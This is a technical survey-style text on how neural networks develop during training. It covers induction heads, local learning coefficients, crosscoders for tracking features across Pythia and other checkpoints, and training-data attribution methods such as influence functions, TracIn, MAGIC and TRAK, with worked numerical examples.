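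Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether these heads explain *in-context learning*, which they define as a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using the earlier ones. They measured it with the difference

In-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. The subtraction removes much of the model's general skill at predicting text, which affects both losses. A more negative score means more in-context learning.

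In models with at least two layers, the size of this difference was less than 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. For the large models, the period between these two points was only 1% to 2% of the training run.

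The researchers also gave each attention head a repeated sequence of random tokens and measured how strongly it attended to the token that should come next. By this measure, induction heads formed in the same window. The total loss had a small bump in that window, which combined better predictions on some tokens with worse predictions on others. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Mrs Dursley".

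Two things that happen together may have a common cause. For instance, the models might have learned at this point to combine layers in general, which would help with many things besides induction. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a vector from the current position with a *key* vector at each earlier one. In the altered "smeared key" models, the key at position j also contains some of the key before it:

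new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. A single layer can now match on the previous token, so an induction head no longer needs two layers. One-layer models had never developed much in-context learning, but with this change they did, and deeper models developed it earlier. The one-layer result counts against the explanation about combining layers. But smeared keys might also help other mechanisms that use neighbouring tokens, so the experiment does not completely isolate induction heads.

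In small models without feed-forward steps, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and only about 15 checkpoints for large models, and they describe that evidence as correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later ablated the top 1% and 3% of heads by matching score in large, widely used models. It concludes that induction heads are essential for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

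The attention heads that perform a task in the finished model may not be the ones that performed it first. Barez and colleagues cite work in which induction heads later turned into another type of head, which came to dominate learning from examples. They also cite controlled experiments in which many heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp change. A developer who sees a sudden change in behaviour may therefore not find a component that changed suddenly.

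The timing also depends on the training set-up. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, for a simplified transformer and task, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long. Olsson and colleagues found the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models they trained, and other models may have a different one.

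### The local learning coefficient

Restricted loss and the in-context learning score both require somebody to know what to look for. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) instead describes how precisely the weights have to be set for the network to keep its current loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than at the checkpoint. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

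apart from a slowly varying factor, and the exponent λ is the LLC. Suppose the loss depends on one weight w and is lowest at w = 0:

- If the loss is w², it stays below ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε. The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the volume is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

A second weight adds another 1/2 if the loss also rises with its square, and nothing if it doesn't affect the loss. A low LLC therefore means many changes to the weights make little difference to the loss, and a rising LLC suggests the network has become more complex. In a real network, researchers estimate the LLC with a random walk through nearby weight settings. The definition assumes the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, which may not be true in the middle of training.

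*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses changes in the estimated LLC to divide training into stages. According to Barez and colleagues, these changes coincide with identifiable events, such as specialised attention heads forming. A refined version measures the LLC of a single head. In a two-layer transformer, heads with the same role had similar LLC curves, which helped researchers find a previously unknown circuit for common token sequences with gaps. The refined version takes a lot of computation, and researchers have so far shown it only on toy models.

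Researchers found these matches by computing the curve for a completed run and then comparing its turning points with events they already knew about. A run contains many events, so some matches could be coincidences. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a change before it happened, which would be a much better test.

### Searching example by example

Another way to find unknown changes is to follow the loss on each example separately. The ICLR Blogposts article records the losses on a fixed set of examples at every checkpoint and applies PCA, which turns the training run into a path on a plane. For a network that grokked modular addition, the path changed direction just as the validation loss dropped. The article also fits a hidden Markov model only to statistics such as the average size of the weights, and uses it to sort the checkpoints into successive phases. The three phases it found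 roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and convergence. Grokking is an unusually clear case, so these results do not show that either method would detect a subtler change.

One example may need several abilities, and then even its own loss curve mixes them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate them with a method called POLCA:

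1. At regular checkpoints, find the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most steeply. Keep each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones, and discard those along which the average loss does not fall over the whole run.
2. For each example x and direction b, estimate how much the movement of the weights along b changed the loss:

   change ≈ (b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ) + a correction for curvature

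Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the example's loss, and Δθ is the change in the weights since the previous checkpoint.
3. Add up these changes over time to get one curve per example and direction.
4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes and look for what those examples have in common.

Suppose an example's gradient is −3 along one direction and 2 along another, and the weights move 0.1 along the first and 0.15 along the second. If we ignore curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.3. The example's total loss doesn't change, but POLCA shows both effects.

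Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that require carrying a 1. In the best group, 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% for POLCA. They also tested it on a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where 22 of the 26 directions they kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. The addition results can be checked against the known digits and carries, but the grammatical labels depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

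POLCA needs closely spaced checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment), and finding the directions takes a lot of computation. Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried it only on these small models. For the fox classifier, a simpler start would be to plot the average loss of captioned foxes, uncaptioned foxes and badgers separately. If the loss of the captioned foxes falls much earlier, the network has probably found something that only they share.

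### A sudden change in Pythia-1.4B

A change can also be visible in the geometry of the activations, without reference to any ability. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, run 96 long documents through a model and describe each document at each layer by two numbers:

u = |δ|² / √tr(C²)

d = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

Here δ is the difference between the document's average token vector and the average for the other documents, C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors within the document, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A high u means the document is easy to tell apart from the others. The effective number of directions in which its tokens vary is d. For example, d is 2 if they vary equally in two directions. If the variances in those directions are 4 and 1, d is 25/17, or about 1.5.

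Each document traces a path on the plane of u and d from layer to layer. In eight trained models from five architecture families, the paths entered the same small region and stayed there. In most of 156 untrained networks, the paths drifted away from it. Song and colleagues then examined 19 checkpoints from one training run of Pythia-1.4B. The share of later-layer positions inside the region jumped from almost zero to the vast majority between steps 256 and 512.

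Position alone can mislead, because the later layers were also in the region at step 0. Song and colleagues therefore measured *inertia*, which is how much each layer's movement continued the movement of the layer before. It was about 0.29 for the untrained networks as a group and about 0 for the trained ones. At step 0 of Pythia-1.4B, inertia matched that of the untrained networks, so the paths were only passing through the region. It dropped to near zero in the same interval as the jump in position.

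Song and colleagues call this a phase transition. But steps 256 and 512 are neighbouring public checkpoints, so the change may have taken up to 256 steps, and their logarithmic time axis makes it look more abrupt. The result also comes from a single run and doesn't show what the model became able to do. Researchers could find out by measuring particular abilities at closely spaced checkpoints in that interval, with several seeds.

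### Forked runs

Checkpoints show the order of events, but an earlier event need not have caused a later one. A *forked run* is a controlled experiment that can test for a cause. The developer copies one checkpoint, continues training from each copy with a single difference in the data, data order or training procedure, and compares the resulting networks. The smeared-key experiment uses the same logic, except that the altered models differ from the start of training.

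To study the shortcut, the developer could fork the fox classifier's training at several checkpoints and continue each in three ways:

- with the original photographs;
- with the caption painted out of all of them;
- with the caption on half of the foxes and half of the badgers.

The second branch shows whether the network's reliance on the caption fades after captions are removed. It may not, since a network that is never shown a caption is never penalised for relying on one. In the third branch, relying on the caption causes errors, so the comparison shows whether the network can unlearn the shortcut. If it can from early checkpoints but not from late ones, the developer knows how early the data must be corrected. Barez and colleagues describe a related result by Achille and colleagues, in which degraded data early in training caused permanent deficits, but the same degradation later did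 not.

The developer needs several copies of each branch, trained on the examples in different orders, to tell an effect of the captions from ordinary variation. How much variation to expect depends on when the fork happens. Barez and colleagues describe work by Frankle and colleagues in which copies that differed only in this kind of randomness could end up with quite different weights if the fork came early, but usually reached closely related solutions if it came later.

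Frankle and colleagues judged this by the *loss barrier* between two networks A and B:

barrier = highest value of L(tθ_A + (1 − t)θ_B) for t between 0 and 1 − average of L(θ_A) and L(θ_B)

This formula mixes the two sets of weights in every proportion and measures how far the loss rises in between. A high barrier suggests the networks work differently, but a barrier near zero does not guarantee that they work the same way, so the developer still has to measure the caption's effect in each branch.

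## Following features and attributions from checkpoint to checkpoint

Suppose the developer trains a probe that reads the caption from one layer at step 1,000, and by step 5,000 the same probe does no better than guessing. The layer may have stopped encoding the caption, or it may now encode it along another direction. In a layer with two units, a caption could add 1 to the first unit at step 1,000 and 1 to the second unit at step 5,000. A probe with weights (1, 0) would work at step 1,000 and fail at step 5,000.

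The *correspondence problem* is that a direction found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at the next. Barez and colleagues compare it to the logit lens's difficulty with early layers. Until someone matches directions across checkpoints, snapshots describe each checkpoint separately and do not show how a feature developed.

A developer who has labels can simply train a new probe at every checkpoint on the same photographs. This shows when the caption becomes readable, whatever direction encodes it. To compare whole layers, researchers can use CKA or an older measure, *SVCCA*, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017. SVCCA keeps the directions with the most variance in each layer, finds the combinations of them that correlate most strongly between the two layers, and averages those correlations. Early work with such measures found that the parts of a network converge at different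 rates during training. But a single number per layer doesn't show which features changed.

Without labels, the developer could fit a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. But SAE features vary with the random seed, so a feature may lack a match for reasons unrelated to the model's training.

Another option is to learn a translation between checkpoints. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tried this on seven language models. They split each checkpoint's activations into directions, then trained a map from the strengths of an earlier checkpoint's directions to those of the final one. When they rebuilt the final model's activations from the translated values, its accuracy at predicting a token typically fell by 2.68 percentage points. Rebuilding a checkpoint's activations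 from the directions that mattered most for its own output lowered accuracy by only 0.80 points. The two procedures selected directions by different criteria, so the translation may not explain the whole difference.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A *crosscoder* needs no translation because it fits one dictionary to all the chosen checkpoints at once. It works like an SAE with a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint but only one sparse code:

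1. Run the same input through every checkpoint c and record the layer's activations h_c.
2. Combine them into a single code, z = ReLU(Σ_c W_c h_c + b).
3. Rebuild each checkpoint's activations from that code, ĥ_c = D_c z + b_c.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce Σ_c ‖h_c − ĥ_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ,c‖, averaged over many inputs.

Here dᵢ,c is column i of D_c, the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. The checkpoints share the strength zᵢ, so the crosscoder matches directions by the inputs they are active on, not by where they point. In the two-unit example, it could represent the caption as one feature whose direction is (1, 0) at step 1,000 and (0, 1) at step 5,000.

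A crosscoder's columns have no fixed length, and the penalty shrinks a feature's column at any checkpoint where the feature does not help to rebuild the activations. The *relative decoder norm* uses this to compare two checkpoints:

relative decoder norm = ‖dᵢ,₂‖ / (‖dᵢ,₁‖ + ‖dᵢ,₂‖)

If the column for the caption has a length of 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one, the result is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75, so the feature is stronger at the later checkpoint. A value of 0.5 would mean it is equally strong at both. The lengths mean little on their own, since doubling zᵢ and halving both columns leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers should also scale the activations of all checkpoints to the same average size, or an overall increase in activations will look like growth in every feature.

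In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked whether these lengths reflect what a checkpoint encodes. For each feature, they trained a new probe at every checkpoint to predict when the feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the column lengths, so probes generally made more accurate predictions when the column was longer.

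A readable feature may still have no effect on the output. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore applies the same ratio to the estimated effect that removing each feature has on a task. If removing the caption feature changes the output by 0.3 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.1 at the later one, this ratio is 0.25. The feature would be stronger at the later checkpoint but affect the output more at the earlier one. The ratio ignores signs, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the other has a ratio of 0.5.

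### The order in which features form

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, language models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints around changes in the models' activations and in their accuracy at subject–verb agreement, such as using "are" after a plural subject. In Pythia, this accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

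For three later Pythia checkpoints, the table divides each feature's total effect on agreement among the checkpoints:

| Feature is active on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

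Features for grammatical classes replaced features for particular words and word pieces. The shift continued after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy hardly changed from then on. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the model had finished learning agreement.

BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, still had some features for a single language at 6 billion tokens, such as one for the main verb in English. By 341 billion tokens, the most important features for agreement overlapped much more between languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of these were for punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand, which they acknowledge is partly subjective. They also looked only at features that matter for agreement, which may not be typical of the layer's other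 features.

Ge and colleagues followed features more closely in time, using 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, and did not select them by task. They found one main group of features that were already present in the untrained network and gradually faded, and another that mostly began to form around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens), with some appearing abruptly and others growing slowly. Most were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 could reach at most 66%. Features therefore generally lasted once they had formed.

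In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for continuing repeated sequences and for particular contexts mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads form much earlier in their own models, at the equivalent of about steps 1,250 to 2,500 in Pythia. The models differ, and features that rely on induction heads may also keep forming long after the heads do.

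More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was weak. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated with the time of the peak at 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

Much of the fall in training loss came before these features formed, as the model's predictions came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Ge and colleagues propose that a model learns such simple statistics before it begins to build features. They found the same turning point near step 1,000 with two other seeds and in a GPT-2 model.

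They also connected individual features to behaviour. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed first, and features marking the end of the phrase "near the desk" formed later. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted subject-verb agreement at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. In a harder task, where the model had to identify who receives an object in a story, removing the top features disrupted performance to a similar degree, but keeping only those features was not enough to preserve it.

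### Drift and false disappearances

A feature can keep its meaning while its direction changes. Ge and colleagues found that most feature directions from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those from after it. Part of this break may be an artefact, because features that have not yet formed have very short columns, whose directions mean little. After step 1,000 the directions rotated slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled those from soon after the features formed. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which directions kept drifting after the features had acquired a clear meaning, before eventually settling. A probe or steering direction is therefore more likely to work at a neighbouring checkpoint late in training than early in training.

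Crosscoders can also make a lasting feature seem to disappear. In Pythia-160M, three dictionary entries were active on long passages of repeated text, each during a different part of training. With larger dictionaries, this concept split into more entries, although nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 used only one of them. When a feature vanishes, the developer should look for another that begins at the same point and has a similar direction.

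The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used crosscoders to study the output matrix of Pythia-1B. With 32 checkpoints from the whole run, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, compared with 0.02% when only the checkpoints from step 256 onwards were used.

### When the output lags behind the layers

He and colleagues studied the output matrix because researchers often date an ability by the model's answers. A token's score is h · w, where h is the last layer's vector and w is the token's row in the matrix. Both change during training, so between two checkpoints the score changes by

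Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

Suppose h and w are single numbers, and h rises from 3 to 4 while w rises from 2 to 5. The score then rises by 14, from 6 to 20. The change in h alone accounts for 2 of this, the change in w alone for 9, and the two changes together for the remaining 3, but this split can't be worked out from the score alone.

To follow the matrix across checkpoints, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its rows, with one code for each token. This requires only the saved weights, not text. In three Pythia models, the matrix reorganised between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. OLMo-2-7B showed its largest change at a similar fraction of training, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

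The layers below the output matrix learned to represent the subject's number before the output matrix learned to use it. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the last layer's vector whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between the singular and plural verb at chance level.

He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the output matrix's learning speed. They compared a probe for how common the next token is with the model's own predictions. The gap between them closed by step 1,024 at normal and four times normal speed, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of normal speed. The final losses were nearly equal. They trained only one model per setting, all with 31 million parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

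If an ability appears very early in training, dating it by the model's answers may therefore place it too late. Plotting a probe's accuracy next to the behaviour would reveal this. The problem is smaller for induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues also measured the heads' attention directly.

### Repeating attribution during training

Attribution largely avoids the correspondence problem, since the lower left corner of a photograph is the same corner at every checkpoint. But the scale of the scores can change. LRP divides up the output, so its scores grow as the output grows, even if the heatmap's pattern stays the same. Suppose all scores are positive, and the caption receives 1 out of a total of 2 at an early checkpoint and 6 out of 20 at a later one. Its score has risen sixfold while its share has fallen from 50% to 30%, so the developer should plot both.

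In *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues applied LRP and Grad-CAM repeatedly while training networks on the small-image datasets FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. They report that the LRP scores grew and their entropy, a measure of their spread, fell. This happened whether or not a network generalised well, so a heatmap that becomes stronger and more concentrated is not evidence that the network has learned a reliable rule. The Grad-CAM values fluctuated too much to give significant results.

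A single score per input feature also hides whether the feature acts alone or together with others. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, track four quantities for each input feature, computed over a sample of inputs:

- *Impact*: the average size of ∂f/∂xᵢ.
- *Volatility*: the variance of ∂f/∂xᵢ.
- *Non-linearity*: the average size of ∂²f/∂xᵢ².
- *Interaction*: the average size of ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, added up over all other input features j.

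For f = x₁ · x₂² at the input (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ have impacts of 1 and 2 and non-linearities of 0 and 2, and both interactions are 2. In ReLU networks the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the method temporarily replaces ReLU with a similar smooth function.

Najafi and colleagues tested this on invented loan data in which one input feature had a simple effect and two others mattered only in combination. The impact of the simple feature rose first. The interaction scores of the other two stayed near zero for about 60 epochs, then rose sharply at the same time as the network's main gain in accuracy. Najafi and colleagues call this the first direct evidence that networks learn simple effects before interactions, but Barez and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar findings. The method suits tables with few columns because the number of second derivatives grows quickly with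 the number of inputs, reaching about 2.5 billion for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

Comparisons of attribution methods carry over better between checkpoints. Duan and colleagues ranked methods on one network trained on aerial and satellite photographs, and the rankings hardly changed between epochs 50 and 200. A developer who has compared methods on a late checkpoint probably doesn't need to repeat the comparison after a little more training. But a method's heatmaps can change even if it still ranks first, so the heatmaps need to be recomputed.

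### Retesting after further training

An explanation tested at only one checkpoint may not hold at others. Fine-tuning a network also produces a new checkpoint, so this matters even to someone who never studies the original training run.

For the caption probe, the developer can apply the old probe to the new checkpoint's activations and also train a new one. These invented accuracies show how to read the results:

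| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99% | The old direction still works |
| 60% | 98% | The layer still encodes the caption, but along another direction |
| 52% | 53% | A linear probe can no longer read the caption from this layer |

Even in the first case, the developer has to repeat the patching or ablation, because the network may no longer use the caption in that layer. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a model kept using the same algorithm while the components that carried it out changed. The old account of the layers may therefore be out of date even if the caption's effect on the output has not changed.

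## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

Checkpoints can show when the fox classifier began to rely on the caption, but not which photographs it learned this from. Training-data attribution is meant to identify them by scoring every training example for its effect on one output.

### What the score should measure

Let f(S) be the output of interest after training on the set of examples S, such as the "fox" score for one test photograph. With D as the full training set, the effect of example i is

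Effect of i = f(D) − f(D without i)

*Leave-one-out retraining* measures this directly by training a new network without the example, and researchers use it as the reference for judging faster methods.

Even one run for each of the 10,000 photographs would not be enough, because the seed also changes the output. Suppose removing one photograph lowers the "fox" score by 0.01 on average, while the score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5. To measure this effect with a standard error of 0.005, the developer would need 20,000 networks trained with the photograph and 20,000 without it. *RL-IF* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where removing one record of an agent's behaviour often changes the result less than the randomness between runs does.

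*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the noise from random seeds by analysing one specific network. It fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, so that only the training data can change the output. Most other methods estimate the average effect of the training data over many seeds.

Leave-one-out scores also miss redundant examples, and each of the 2,000 captioned foxes is largely redundant. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case with four groups of examples, where the network learns a behaviour only if its data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any single group changes nothing, so all four leave-one-out scores are 0, even though removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behaviour. *Data Shapley* applies Shapley values to training examples and would give each group a score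 of 1/4, but exact scores require a training run for every subset.

### Influence functions

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of an example from the finished network, without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep networks in 2017. The method gives example m a little extra weight ε in the average training loss and asks how the best weights θ would move. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, and keeping it at zero requires

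dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(m)

Here ∇L(m) is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place and one example moves them little. Multiplying by the gradient of the test photograph's loss gives the influence on that loss:

Influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m)

Removing the example from a training set of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −Influence / n.

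Suppose a model has a single weight θ, trained by minimising the average of ½(θ − z)² over ten numbers z. The best θ is their mean, which is 5. One of the numbers is 14, and removing it lowers the mean to 4, so θ falls by 1. The influence function predicts a fall of 0.9, because H is 1, the gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, and ε is −1/10.

Deep networks violate the assumptions behind this calculation. Barez and colleagues point out that training rarely ends exactly at a minimum, and that the Hessian usually has no inverse or an unstable one. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, the inverse multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1,000. Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI, where G is the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and λ is a positive constant. This sum always has an inverse, but the score now estimates how the finished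 network would change if the example counted slightly more or less, while its weights and predictions stayed close to their present values. Retraining from scratch without the example can give a different result.

The matrix is also far too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of G has 10¹² entries. *K-FAC* treats each layer separately and assumes that the activations entering a layer are independent of the gradients coming back to it. It then needs to store only two matrices of a million entries each for that layer. *EK-FAC* improves the approximation by correcting its eigenvalues, and has made influence functions usable on language models with billions of parameters.

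The top-scoring examples may still be unhelpful. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) found that influence functions often picked outliers or images with a high loss. Earlier studies found that such images can rank near the top for many test images. Bacha and George preferred the cosine similarity between the training and test images' gradients, which leaves out the Hessian and ignores the gradients' sizes. The images it ranked highest looked more like the test image, which makes them easier to understand but does not show that they had more effect.

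### TracIn and methods that follow the whole run

*TracIn* uses checkpoints instead of the Hessian. One step of plain gradient descent on example m, with learning rate η, changes the test loss by about −η ∇L(test) · ∇L(m). TracIn reverses the sign, so that a positive score means the example reduced the test loss, and adds up the results over the saved checkpoints t:

TracIn = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(test; θₜ) · ∇L(m; θₜ)

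Suppose there are two checkpoints, the learning rate is 0.1 at both, and the dot products are 3 and −1. The terms are 0.3 and −0.1, so the score is 0.2. The example helped at the earlier checkpoint and did some harm at the later one. Dot products of −1 and 3 would also give 0.2, and so would 1 and 1. The total doesn't show when the example mattered, so a developer who wants to know that needs to save the separate terms too.

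TracIn can miss changes between checkpoints. It also counts each step's immediate effect but not how later steps alter that effect. For example, when the earlier one-weight model trains on one number z per step with a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces θ with 0.9θ + 0.1z. Raising z by 1 at the last of 20 steps raises the final θ by 0.1. The same increase at the first step raises the final θ by only 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.014, because each later step shrinks the change by 10%.

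MAGIC does follow these later effects. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and runs a backward pass through the entire training run to compute the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. Together, these derivatives form the *metagradient*. To predict the output without a set of examples, MAGIC subtracts the sum of their derivatives from the original output. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes, a single metagradient therefore gives predictions for every possible subset, although each new test output needs its own metagradient. The metagradient is a sum over training steps, so it can also show when in training an example mattered.

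The method requires training to be *smooth*, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so developers may have to modify them. Ilyas and Engstrom's simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. MAGIC then can't attribute anything to those first steps, which could be a serious gap for the caption because networks sometimes learn shortcuts very early.

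*SOURCE* is a compromise. It divides training into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each, according to *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for data attribution.

### Datamodels and TRAK

A *datamodel* predicts the output from the list of examples in the training set. The researcher trains many networks on random subsets and fits

f(S) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ

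where sᵢ is 1 if the subset S contains example i and 0 otherwise. The coefficient wᵢ is the example's score. This is LIME's approach applied to training examples. The scores describe what actually happened when networks trained on different data, but they can take a very large number of runs to estimate.

*TRAK* approximates a datamodel from a few trained networks. It treats each network as linear in its weights near their final values and compresses the gradients by random projection. For a classifier, the score from one network is

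TRAKᵢ = φ(test)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(i) · (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ is the compressed gradient of the log-odds of the correct class, the rows of Φ are these gradients for all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct class of example i. The formula has the same structure as an influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. If the network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the example gets a factor of only 0.01. Averaging over several networks reduces the effect of the random seed.

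| Method | What it needs | Uses the course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, datamodels | Outputs of many new networks | No |
| Influence functions | Final weights | No |
| TRAK | Final weights of one or more networks | No |
| TracIn | Checkpoints | Yes, at those checkpoints |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints | Yes, in a few segments |
| MAGIC | Every training step | Yes |

For language models, a developer can also search the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* finds the longest matching passages among trillions of tokens. Barez and colleagues treat this kind of search as a test for memorised text. A match does not show that a document influenced the output, since the model might have written the same sentence without it. An influential document may also share no wording with the output.

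### Checking the scores by retraining

Single examples have effects too small to measure reliably, so researchers test whether the scores predict the effect of removing many examples at once. The usual measure is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS):

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the examples.
2. Train networks on each subset with several seeds and average their outputs for a test example.
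3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between these sums and the measured outputs, then average it over many test examples.

An LDS of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance. The LDS does not measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. It also assumes that effects are additive, so a method gets no credit for detecting that two groups can replace each other.

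Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the examples. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while TRAK and EK-FAC reached 0.25 at best. For the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two did no better than guessing. The comparison favours MAGIC because the predictions concerned one run with a fixed seed, while the other methods estimate average behaviour across runs. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of removed data rose to 20%, which is the share of captioned foxes in the fox classifier's data.

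In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) tested predictions of average behaviour by fine-tuning GPT-2 on random halves of a collection of Wikipedia text, with five seeds for each half. EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464, so they accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in rank.

Part of such a shortfall can come from the test itself. If λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, then averaging R seeds changes the ordinary correlation to

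measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues estimated λ at 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. At that value, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one seed per subset, and about 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, λ was 0.39, so removing the noise would raise the correlation only from 0.464 to about 0.48, and most of the shortfall must have another cause.

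Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with half to a fifth as many training runs. A separate correction for having few subsets made scores from 32 subsets as accurate as scores from 96. Two LDS values are comparable only if they were computed with the same model, share of removed data and number of seeds, or were corrected for the differences.

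Nobody can retrain the largest models hundreds of times to test an attribution method. As a substitute, *Bergson* offers a set of artificial facts that developers can use to test whether attribution finds the training texts that logically imply an answer. A method that passes has found relevant texts, but nobody has measured what removing those texts would do.

### Dividing the output among weights, examples and steps

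The methods so far give each training example one score for an output. Another approach starts from the fact that the final weights equal the initial weights plus all the updates made in training. Pfahler and Morik (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, saved every update and used the updates to divide up the activations of single layers. If Δₜ is the change in a layer's weight matrix W at step t, and h is the vector entering the layer, the step's score is the dot product

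(Wh) · (Δₜh)

A large score means the update pushed the layer's result in the direction it finally took. An update normally comes from a batch of examples from different classes, so Pfahler and Morik trained on batches dominated by one class, which let them attribute each update to a class.

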